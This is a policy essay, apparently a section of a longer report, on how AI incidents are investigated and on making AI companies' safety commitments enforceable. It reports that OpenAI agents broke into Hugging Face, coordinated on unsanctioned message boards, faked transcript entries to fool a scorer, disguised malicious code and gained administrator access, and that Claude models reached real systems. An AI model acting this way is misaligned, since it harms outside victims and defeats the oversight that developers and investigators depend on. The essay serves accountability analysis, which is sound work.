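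The inference is plausible, since hundreds of agents wrote about the scorer at length while they worked. But the investigators completed only the first half of the method in *Model Incrimination*. To test the inference, they could have given the same model the same task and told it truthfully that nobody would check how it got the data. If the model then stopped looking for clues about the scorer, that would have been much stronger evidence.

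The agents also faked entries in at least 96 of their own transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the fakes METR noticed were small, obvious experiments. In the cases METR saw, agents that wrote about tampering with transcripts were always trying to fool the automated scorer, although Common Dreams told its readers that the agents had hidden their behaviour from OpenAI's staff. METR did find a few attempts to deceive people, mostly at Hugging Face, such as a harmless-sounding description attached to malicious code. It could not rule out worse examples.

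### How the investigation compares with the proposal

| What METR's proposal calls for | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only. OpenAI had shut down the model behind about 95% of the agents. |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, with the agents' unedited reasoning, covering a little over 90% of activity on the main board |
| Staff interviews | Nine researchers |
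| Search of the training data | Out of scope |
| Retraining without suspect data | Out of scope |
| Test of the planned remedy | Out of scope |

The investigators therefore completed most of the third step and none of the fourth or fifth. Readers can learn a lot from their work about what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, but not whether OpenAI has fixed the cause.

OpenAI said that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the main model, and that even its own researchers could not use it. Shutting the model down was a sensible precaution just after the attack. A month later, OpenAI could perhaps have let investigators run it on a system sealed off from the internet. Without access to the model, they could not find out what it would have done in other circumstances, which was one of the questions in METR's proposal.

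The agreed period, from 26 June to 13 July, was also narrow. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and that agents continued to break into its own systems after 13 July. Both were out of scope, as were the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in, and the quality of the company's internal investigation. Investigators limited in this way might describe the incident very well and still miss an earlier cause.

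OpenAI could also redact any non-public information apart from the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public version to 30. METR paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where noted. Readers could see much more of the important evidence than in METR's November study of research speed at Anthropic.

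### Using a suspect to analyse the evidence

Three people working for six days would each have had to read about 72 transcripts a day. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, and a million tokens would fill several long novels. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack.

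These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, some of it wrong. One missed a large amount of data when making an early chart. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent in the attack had disguised malicious code, and the analysing agent failed to make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysing agent then suggested that the first had been too harsh, because the other agents on the message board had approved the action.

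METR saw no specific sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied in its analysis, but was not confident it would have noticed. It worried that reading about agents helping each other might make the model more inclined to help them too. It also said the work would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI. That is surely right, but it doesn't explain why METR had to use this particular model. A model from another developer might have been less sympathetic to the agents, though OpenAI would have had to trust a competitor's system with its secrets.

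An easier safeguard would be to plant known examples in the transcripts. If investigators hid 50 cases of deception and the analysing agents found 30, readers would expect that the agents had missed many real cases too. This would not catch a model that recognised the planted cases and reported only those, so people would still have to read some transcripts.

### Critics of the report

Critics thought the team was too small, the scope too narrow, and the use of GPT-5.6 Sol unacceptable if the models might really be scheming together. Some also refused to call the report independent. OpenAI could redact it, stop providing credits, or invite nobody next time, while still getting the good publicity of an outside investigation.

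METR acknowledged much of this in the report. It wrote that it knew a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators. This affected some of its decisions during drafting, editing and redaction. METR also made changes in response to OpenAI's comments on the report's structure, emphasis and tone, but stood by its substantive claims.

METR defended the report by saying that OpenAI had brought in outside investigators during its own inquiry, answered their questions candidly and given them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. When the investigators said their evidence was incomplete, OpenAI found more and invited them back. METR considers this an excellent precedent.

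The extra visits are the best evidence for METR's view, because the report became much more informative each time. Without the third visit, the published conclusions would have been based on less than half of the relevant activity. But the investigators got that visit because OpenAI agreed to it, so the precedent doesn't help when a company is unwilling. METR's worry about discouraging invitations would also be mostly irrelevant if companies had to accept investigations.

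### What 1,300 transcripts can miss

Suppose investigators pick 1,300 transcripts at random from a much larger set and none shows a certain behaviour, such as an agent secretly copying itself. If a fraction *p* of all the transcripts contained that behaviour, the chance of the sample missing it would be (1 − *p*)¹³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.0023. The investigators could then say with 95% confidence that the behaviour occurs in no more than about 0.23% of transcripts.

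Among 20,000 agents, a limit of 0.23% would still allow for 46 cases. Those 46 could do a lot of harm, since a single agent started the message board that about 1,200 used. To bring the limit down to one in 100,000, investigators would need about 300,000 random transcripts with no cases. Both limits assume that the analysing agents recognise every case. If they caught only half, the limit for 1,300 transcripts would double to about 0.46%.

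The transcripts from OpenAI were not a random sample, so even the 0.23% limit does not apply to them. OpenAI found nearly 1,200 of them by searching for agents that had used the main message board. They are close to a complete set for those agents, which is better than a sample for reconstructing what happened on the board. But they show almost nothing about agents that never used it. If an agent did something worse by itself or on another board, its transcript could be missing from the set, however many the investigators read.

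The investigators learned this from an earlier set of about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had compiled by searching for signs of the intrusion. To see how much was missing, they sampled 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack on Hugging Face, and at first the investigators could trace only three. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger scale and estimated that the set contained roughly 30% of the activity.

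They repeated the check on the final set and could link 99 out of 100 messages to an agent in it. Because these messages were a random sample, one failure in 100 is compatible with a true failure rate of almost 5%, which fits METR's estimate that agents in the set wrote well over 95% of the messages. Investigators can use a check like this whenever a company chooses the evidence, if they have a second record to compare it with.

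### Anthropic's missing transcripts

Anthropic had a similar problem when it reviewed its own cybersecurity tests after OpenAI's disclosure. The review covered about 141,000 transcripts, more than a hundred times as many as METR read at OpenAI. Anthropic announced in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

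The first review still missed an incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had used an AI agent to search for tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, but the search overlooked one set of transcripts. In August, Anthropic's staff came across this set while gathering material for METR and found that it contained a fourth incident, from January. The size of the first review had made no difference because it did not include these transcripts.

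Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is fairly reassuring about break-ins over the internet, but much less so about other kinds of misbehaviour, which the first scan was not designed to find. Like METR's work at OpenAI, the search also relied on a model to judge related models.

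In all four cases, the test instructions said that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the real internet. If Claude believed the instructions, it had a much better excuse than OpenAI's agents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) still blames the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task, as well as poor operational security.

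Anthropic announced that it planned to have METR review the incidents independently. This review is separate from METR's study of research speed. It was useful even before METR reached any conclusions, because Anthropic found the fourth incident only when it had to prepare evidence for someone else. METR could add most by examining the causes Anthropic has named. For instance, to check whether motivated reasoning contributed, investigators could rerun the tests with clearer signs that the targets were real and see whether Claude explained those signs away.

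### Incidents that come to light late

Outsiders cannot investigate an incident until they know it happened. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026) reports that by 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. Information Age reported in November that an OpenAI agent had breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but that the government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

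A commentary in Fortune (2026) argued in August that the public knew about the hacking incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. This slightly overstates the case for the attack on Hugging Face, which noticed the intruders itself. The Decoder reports that OpenAI took at least a week from the start of the incident to realise that its own models were responsible, and that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by then.

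The argument is much stronger for incidents without an outside victim. *Anthropic isn't talking in that much detail in public* calls it fortunate that the agents attacked another company, because the public would otherwise never have learned of the failures inside OpenAI. Nobody outside OpenAI would have noticed the message boards that agents were using in training in May, though the boards would have been a useful warning.

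If OpenAI reports an incident late, it may not have noticed the incident, may not have realised that its agents caused it, or may have known and said nothing. In a letter that Capitol Releases (2026) published, Senator Richard Blumenthal asked how OpenAI had failed to notice nearly 20,000 covert messages that its agents posted on public websites over several weeks. He also quoted an OpenAI employee who had told Time that related incidents had "been happening for a while".

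A log would help to separate late detection from late disclosure if it gave four dates for each incident: when it happened, when the company noticed, when it told the people affected, and when it told the public. A long gap between the first two dates points to weak monitoring. A long gap after the company noticed means somebody decided to wait. Only this second kind of delay would break a legal deadline that starts when the company finds out, so such a deadline might even reward a company for not looking very hard for incidents.

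A company can have good reasons to delay publication. The first account may be wrong, as the early descriptions of the agents' motive were, and a company should fix a security hole before describing it in public. Neither reason justifies a delay in telling the victim. OpenAI could have told the Australian government in confidence as soon as it knew, and published the details later.

### Preserving the evidence

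Investigators who arrive weeks later depend on what the company has kept. At OpenAI, the transcripts did not record the time of each action, so METR had to estimate the times from clues in the text. System resets had erased records of some of the agents' activity, and an unknown share of the transcripts ended too early.

The record of the message board may have had a worse weakness, because agents could probably have edited or deleted messages before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended. According to OpenAI, agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the messages by 19 July. METR thought tampering was unlikely, because it saw no agent succeed in it during the period it studied and the agents had little reason to try, but it could not rule it out.

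AI agents may be able to alter the records of what they did, so a company should copy its logs, as it makes them, to a separate system that its agents cannot reach. When an incident comes to light, the company should also save the models, their instructions, the relevant training data and any alerts from its monitoring system before engineers start repairs. An encrypted model still counts as preserved evidence if the company also keeps the key.

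Storing all logs forever would be expensive, and customer transcripts may contain private information. A company could delete most logs after a fixed period and suspend deletion as soon as it suspects a serious incident. The period would have to be fairly long. If OpenAI had kept its logs for only 30 days, it would have deleted those from May before it disclosed the attack in July.

### A federal investigating body

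Companies don't have to keep this evidence for METR or hand it over. Arnold and Llerena want Congress to create a federal body that could compel documents and testimony after a serious AI incident. It would have staff able to examine the systems involved and could bring in outside experts such as METR. Common Dreams reports that their model is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air crashes in the United States. To protect developers, they would allow an investigation only after a clear trigger, limit it to the incident, and legally protect some confidential information.

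With these powers, investigators of the Hugging Face attack could have chosen their own dates and followed the message boards back to May. They could have required OpenAI to let them run the main model, search its training data and publish their findings without the company's approval. They would still have had the same huge number of transcripts to get through, and GPT-5.6 Sol would have been no better at analysis.

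Congress can already investigate incidents itself, and the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen urged it to in *Congressional Open Letter 7.29.26* (2026). Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI's Sam Altman 16 questions to answer by 1 October, according to *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* (midian182, TechSpot). Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September, where METR's president, Chris Painter, stressed that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have actually done (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). Hawley said Altman had declined an invitation to the hearing (Liu, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, 2026).

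Senate committees can issue subpoenas if an invitation is refused. But senators are not equipped to work through a thousand transcripts, and a committee may lose interest when news coverage fades. Lawsuits such as California's against OpenAI can also force the release of documents, though each side looks for evidence that helps it win.

Air-crash investigation separates the search for causes from the question of who should pay. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can make recommendations but cannot fine an airline or ground a plane, and US law bars people who sue for damages from using its reports as evidence. Manufacturers and airlines supply technical experts to its investigations because they know their aircraft best, but they may not send lawyers in that role. A body that investigates AI incidents could adopt these rules, which should make engineers more willing to admit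 mistakes but would frustrate people who want companies punished.

The comparison with aviation is weaker on when to start an investigation. A plane crash is obvious, but OpenAI took a week to recognise its own agents' attack. If only serious harm to an outsider triggered an investigation, the body would have had no reason to visit OpenAI in May. Aviation rules do cover some near misses. For example, an airline must immediately notify the NTSB of a fire in flight, even if nobody is hurt. An AI equivalent might be agents communicating through a channel their developers had not approved, or gaining administrator access that nobody gave them.

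Arnold and Llerena would limit an investigation to "the incident", a term that also needs a careful definition. Developers have good reason to fear an agency that uses one break-in as an excuse to search the whole company. But METR proposes investigating how a behaviour arose in training, and the cause may lie months earlier and in a different model. The law could let investigators trace a cause as far back as the evidence allows, while keeping them out of unrelated parts of the business.

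A break-in may be a crime as well as an accident. When an air crash looks like an intentional crime, the NTSB hands the lead to the FBI. It is unclear how that rule would apply to an attack that AI agents carried out and no person ordered, so Congress would have to decide which agency gets the evidence first.

The body would also face the same shortage of experts as auditors. If it relied on METR for most of its expertise, it would inherit METR's ties to the companies. The body could at least pay METR and guarantee its access, so METR would not have to worry about whether OpenAI would invite it back.

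The body could lose political support, like the board that oversees American auditors. The US Chemical Safety Board investigates industrial accidents and, like the NTSB, has no power to punish anyone. The first Trump administration repeatedly proposed abolishing it, but it survived because Congress kept funding it.

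## Writing company commitments that are hard to abandon

Outside investigators can recommend changes but cannot order them. A company acts on a bad finding if it wants to, if the law requires it to, or if it has promised in advance to act. AI companies have made many such promises, mostly in their published safety frameworks.

Even a promise that no court would enforce can put pressure on a company, as long as outsiders can tell when the company has broken it. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new safety team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024, as the team was breaking up, that the team had never received anything near that amount. The promise was unusually specific, but it had no yearly schedule, so OpenAI could have replied that it still had three years left. Nobody outside the company was tracking how much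 computing power the team received.

### What a checkable promise has to settle

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It says that companies should ensure their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). This is a typical vague promise, and the table shows it rewritten so that an outsider could check it.

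| Part | In the Accord | In a checkable version |
|---|---|---|
| Who promises | Companies that train and deploy frontier models | The parent company, for itself, its subsidiaries and any future owner |
| What triggers the duty | "Unintended" access, with no rule for what counts | An agent running on any of the company's models, released or not, enters a system without its owner's permission |
| What must then happen | Companies "ensure" that it never occurs | The company stops the agents, saves the logs and the model, tells the system's owner, and fixes the cause before resuming similar work |
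| By when | No deadline | It stops the agents within an hour of noticing, tells the owner within three days and publishes an account within 60 days |
| Who verifies | An outside auditor that the company hires | An outside evaluator reads the incident log every month and searches a random sample of transcripts for cases the company missed |
| Who may change it | No rule | The board, after publishing the change and its reasons 90 days ahead |
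| What follows a breach | No stated consequence | The company announces the breach within a week and stops using the model internally until the evaluator confirms a fix |

The exact numbers of hours and days are open to argument, but the bigger change is that the company promises actions instead of an outcome. Nobody knows how to guarantee that an agent will never break into anything, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed incidents before the Accord. A company that promises this will soon break its word, and after that people will have little reason to take the promise seriously. But a company that promises only actions could follow the procedure perfectly while its agents broke into a new system every week. So it should also set a limit, such as two break-ins in three months, beyond which it halts the kind of work that caused them.

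The trigger needs the most careful drafting because companies can argue about whether it has occurred. In March 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public without the safety report that usually accompanies a new model. It said the release was "experimental" and the report would come when the model was generally available. About 60 British politicians later accused Google of breaking a promise to be open about its testing. If the promise had defined a release as the first day anyone outside the company could use the model, there would have been little dispute about whether the report was due.

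The three-day deadline starts only when the company notices the break-in, so the evaluator has to search for break-ins the company missed as well as read the log.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised that independent experts would carry out some of their security testing. AllSides' *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other tech firms agree to AI safeguards* (2023) noted that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Tech Policy Press' *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count* welcomed the commitments but found them vague or incomplete on accountability, enforcement and timelines.

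Researchers later scored 16 companies that had made these commitments on how well their public conduct matched their promises. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum all scored at least 60%. But on protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to run a model, the average was 17%, and eleven of the 16 companies scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia. A zero shows that outsiders had no way to check a company's promise, but it does not prove that the company's security was bad, because the researchers could count only what it had disclosed.

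Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, using an idea that METR, then called ARC Evals, had helped to develop. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based loosely on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous microbes. Anthropic would test its models at set intervals. If a model reached a dangerous level before the matching safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training or hold back the release until they were. Only the board could approve changes. The policy was much more precise than the White House commitments, but Anthropic did nearly all of the checking itself.

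Anthropic's policy was precise enough to reveal small failures that would not have breached a vaguer one. In October 2024 the company admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had replaced some of the tests named in the policy with others it considered better. Neither lapse did any obvious harm.

Anthropic made a more worrying change in May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied its third safety level. It narrowed that level's security standard, which no longer required protecting the model's weights against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee with some access to the systems that held them. Anthropic treated that threat as one for a higher level. This is partly reasonable, because determined insiders are very hard to stop. But when a company changes a standard days before having to meet it, outsiders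 can't tell whether it learned something new or was going to miss the deadline.

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 spread the idea of safety frameworks to the rest of the industry. Sixteen companies signed at first, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a framework with thresholds for severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds. Much of what else they promised is hard to check. Under *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), for example, companies have to assign "sufficient resources" to keeping their commitments, but each company decides for itself what is sufficient and also sets its own risk thresholds.

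Publication was the only part with a firm deadline, the Paris summit of February 2025. METR counted twelve companies with published policies that spring, out of 20 signatories. Elon Musk's xAI released a draft on the day the summit opened. The draft covered only future models, and xAI said it would revise it within three months. It missed that deadline without comment and published the final version in August. About two fifths of the signatories fell short on publication, the easiest promise to check, and they faced no consequences.

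### Clauses about what competitors do

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, that allows it to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stricter than the competitor's.

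OpenAI reasoned that its requirements should reflect the dangers people actually face. If anyone can already get dangerous help from a competitor's model, withholding the same help protects fewer people. The public acknowledgement is also valuable, since a company that relaxed its rules in secret would mislead outsiders. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether each condition had been met. The test of overall risk also works badly if several companies apply it. If five companies relaxed their safeguards and each added a tenth to the original danger, each would consider its own increase small, but together they would have increased the danger by half.

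Anthropic went further in February 2026 with the third version of its policy, which dropped the promise to unilaterally stop training whenever its safeguards fell behind. The company separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and said it would delay development only under narrower conditions, which depended partly on whether it was ahead of its competitors. In return, it promised to publish a roadmap of safety goals and to issue risk reports every three to six months, some of which outsiders would review.

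Anthropic gave several reasons. The science of testing was too weak to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. The political climate had turned against regulation, so the laws it had hoped would get other developers to follow had not passed. It could not meet some of the highest security requirements without help from governments. And if one careful developer stopped while the rest continued, the least careful would set the pace. The same reasoning later led Amodei to support pacing commitments, which are promises to limit how fast capabilities advance if others do the same.

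Anthropic was right that it can be hard to tell when a company has crossed a threshold. METR's eleven-week study of its research speed did not settle whether Anthropic had crossed one. A company could keep its commitment despite this uncertainty by promising to treat a threshold as crossed whenever an outside evaluator cannot rule it out. That would give the company a reason to pay for better measurements.

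The argument about competitors is harder to answer. A pause by one company might well achieve little, and that company could lose its influence over everyone else. But Anthropic knew it had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. It withdrew the promise about two and a half years later, as its models were getting closer to the dangers the promise was meant to address.

The revised policy makes a weaker promise for an emergency, but it gives outsiders much more to examine in ordinary times. They can check a risk report every few months. METR did so, and in May it caught a survey answer that Anthropic had miscounted. Nobody had been able to test the earlier promise to pause, because Anthropic never announced that the conditions for pausing had been met.

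### Why companies should be able to change their rules

Companies need to be able to change their commitments, because rules that never change soon become bad ones. *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks*, the 2023 White House text, applies only to models more powerful than any released at the time, and lists GPT-4 and Claude 2 among those already released. That was a sensible way to single out the most dangerous models in 2023. Read literally, the text would now cover many cheap models that nobody considers dangerous, and it has no rule for distinguishing them from frontier models.

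Tests become outdated even faster. If Anthropic had been bound by the tests it named in 2023, it would have had to keep using them after finding better ones. A fixed rule can even do harm. A company that had promised to publish a full description of its monitoring system would have to either break its promise or help attackers.

The usual answer is to keep the goals fixed and let the methods change, as Brundage and colleagues suggest for audits. That approach would have allowed Anthropic's new tests in 2024. But it doesn't settle what to do when a company decides the goal itself was a mistake, as Anthropic did about pausing unilaterally.

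Making a promise easier to tighten than to loosen would help. A stricter rule could take effect at once, while a looser one could take effect only 90 days after publication and exclude any model whose training had already begun. Anthropic could still have narrowed its security standard under this system, but not in time for Claude Opus 4. In a real emergency, for example if a rule exposed a security hole, the company could suspend the rule immediately and announce the suspension, which would lapse after 30 days unless an outside evaluator agreed to extend it.

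Companies and outsiders will often disagree about whether a change weakens a commitment. The February 2026 revision weakened the promise to pause but strengthened the promise to report, and reasonable people can weigh those changes differently. An evaluator that had read the company's unpublished evidence could at least publish its own opinion during the 90 days.

A company may promise less if it knows that the promise will be hard to withdraw. Anthropic might never have offered to pause in 2023 if its lawyers had thought the offer was permanent. Outsiders might still prefer a modest promise that the company keeps through a bad year, because they can plan around it.

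### The White House Accord

The Accord is the most recent attempt to get the leading companies to make the same promises. Its signatories were Google's Sundar Pichai, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Elon Musk for xAI and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. President Trump also signed it, and on the same day he ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence," his administration's preferred term.

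The text takes up one page, with the signatures on another. According to Mascellino, it describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work as intended and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
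3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

Some accounts, including Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, call the document the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Both names refer to the same document, since the six companies, the four points and the White House meeting behind it are the same.

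The September text had no dates. On 3 December, after a meeting with the administration's AI task force, the White House published a timetable. Stan (2026) lists five commitments in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim to hold" a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The statement names SpaceX instead of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

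These dates are an improvement because on New Year's Day anyone will be able to ask each of the six companies who its auditor is. But the auditor has no deadline for finishing, and can start work a month before the company has to have any standards to audit. Each company also writes its own standards and can set them as low as it likes.

The deadline may change very little for some signatories. METR already works inside Anthropic, and OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November, so both companies could probably name an evaluator they already have. The deadline will be a better test of Nvidia and SpaceX, which have had much less outside scrutiny.

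The Accord has no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Asked about oversight, he told reporters that it was very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models, although the Accord he had just signed relies on outsiders doing so. Amodei called it only "a start", and Zuckerberg used the same words, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Trump's adviser David Sacks was more satisfied and said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

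The companies also intended the 2023 commitments as a start, to last until regulation covered the same issues, but Congress has still not passed that regulation. Five of the six signatories had already made the 2023 commitments, so they have now promised two presidents that outsiders will test their systems, though neither text specifies who the outsiders should be.

### The argument over who counts as an auditor

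The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally prefers voluntary standards to regulation, gave the Accord qualified support. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) called it "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation but thought other questions about governing frontier AI remained unanswered.

Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, thinks the Accord's biggest gap concerns auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord does not define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. In one of her examples, a firm helps design a company's controls and then audits them. In another, an evaluator agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable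 report, which customers mistake for an endorsement of the whole system.

Desai proposes minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial ties before the work begins, and independent review of the assessors' quality. The proposals are sensible, but her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assessments, as Fortune disclosed when it published her article. A rule requiring accreditation would bring the firm customers and might exclude research groups that had never applied for it. Desai accepts that neither technical evaluators, who understand how models behave, nor assurance firms, which know how to examine controls and evidence, can do the whole job alone.

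A second auditor made a similar case in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), arguing that rules would also protect auditors who do the work properly from being undercut by those who don't. This argument is also self-interested but probably correct. If a company only has to hire an auditor by 31 December, it has no reason to pay for months of work when another firm offers a certificate after two weeks.

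Which of Anthropic's evaluators would qualify as external auditors depends on the definition. Accenture could qualify under the Accord as it stands, but its business ties to Anthropic would rule it out under the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions. A scheme that selected mainly for long experience of company audits might accept Accenture and reject METR.

### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

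Companies do sometimes follow their own rules even when it means holding back a product. On 28 September 2026, the day before the Accord, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that the model had shown more deception and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

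This is better evidence than any published policy, because OpenAI gave up something it wanted. Google released Gemini 4 Argon two days later, and other new models followed within weeks, so OpenAI held back while a competitor was moving quickly. In November OpenAI wrote that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

This is only one case, though, and OpenAI was under unusual pressure. The Hugging Face attack was two months old, a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on it, and another embarrassing model would have hurt the company badly. The public accounts don't show how far short the model fell, or whether OpenAI would have made the same decision in a quieter year. The delay was also fairly short, as GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November.

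On the day of the Accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had ignored staff's security concerns months before the Hugging Face attack. Duball adds that, according to company emails seen by the newspaper, the executives had called for faster testing, which went ahead without adequate security checks. So within one year, OpenAI managers overrode concerns raised by staff, but tests run by staff stopped a release. One plausible explanation for the difference is that the July attack changed how managers weighed such warnings. Another is that a failed test is harder to overrule than a colleague's concern, because someone has to sign off on releasing a model that has missed a written standard.

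If the second explanation is right, companies should turn more of their staff's concerns into tests with a pass mark. The Accord's internal teams could do this, but under the September text they check the controls and report to the board, with no power to stop anything.

### Boards, a trust and a foundation

A board committee's ability to protect a promise depends on who can replace its members. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes, so he can remove any director who opposes him. Holding the committee meeting planned for January would not by itself give anyone the power to overrule him.

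Anthropic designed the Long-Term Benefit Trust for this problem. The trustees own no shares in the company, and their power to elect directors grew in stages to cover a majority of the board. A shareholder who wanted Anthropic to drop its safety policy would therefore have trouble installing directors who agreed. But as Anthropic explained in 2023, a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the Trust without the trustees' consent.

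When the company went public on 19 November 2026, new shareholders did not immediately gain that supermajority. The Associated Press reported that the base offering was 980 million shares, and the first day's closing price valued the company at about $1.75 trillion. The new shares were only about 5% of the total. The risk will grow as employees and early investors sell to funds that know Anthropic mainly as a stock. The share price is also a daily reminder to everyone inside the company of what a delayed release would cost them.

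Listing helps in one respect, because many investors could now sue over how Anthropic's directors weigh its stated public purpose. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors have to balance shareholders' returns against that purpose. In a private company, shareholders can sue over this duty only if they hold at least 2% of the shares, but in a listed one, $2 million worth is enough, or about 24,000 shares at Anthropic's offer price. Few of these suits would succeed, because the law protects directors who make an informed decision without a personal conflict of interest. A shareholder who thought Anthropic was being too careful could also sue.

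The more serious limit is that the Trust controls who sits on the board, but those directors can still decide to weaken a promise. The Trust already existed when Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025 and when it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally in February 2026. The directors the trustees had chosen may have thought both changes were right, in which case the Trust worked as designed without preventing either one.

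Since OpenAI restructured in October 2025, a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, has appointed the directors of the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated conditions, among them that directors must consider only the mission when they decide questions of safety and security, and that the Foundation's safety committee can halt a release, a power the Accord does not give its board committees.

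But the Foundation has a large financial stake in the company it supervises, about 26% at the time of the restructuring. Basu reports that OpenAI was seeking money in September at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion. At that valuation, even a fifth of the company would be worth $280 billion. The Foundation's directors do not personally receive this money, but it funds their charitable plans, and most of them also sit on the company's board. Altman has recognised that investors can distort decisions, and said OpenAI would delay going public until it could "make confident safety decisions".

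OpenAI's nonprofit board also failed the one time it used its strongest formal power. In November 2023 the directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees, many of whom were about to sell shares, threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. They had given the public almost no evidence for their decision, so employees and investors had little reason to take their side. A safety committee that halted a release today would be in a stronger position if an outside evaluator had already published what was wrong with the model.

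## Enforcing safety duties by law

OpenAI's board reversed its most drastic decision within five days. A company can drop a safety promise almost as quickly, but neither it nor its next owner can repeal a law. The state can also demand information, fine a company that disobeys, and take it to court, where an independent judge decides what the law means.

Court enforcement would have been useful in March 2025, when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public, called the release "experimental" and postponed the safety report. California's law, which did not yet exist, requires a report by the day a company makes a new frontier model available to others. Under it, Google could have cited an exception for models given to outsiders mainly for development or evaluation, but it would have had to persuade a court that ordinary users received the model mainly to evaluate it.

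### What California, New York and the EU require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) was the first American state law on catastrophic risks from frontier AI. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shares much of its wording by design, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul thought the original New York bill was not specific enough, and in March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. Illinois has enacted a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

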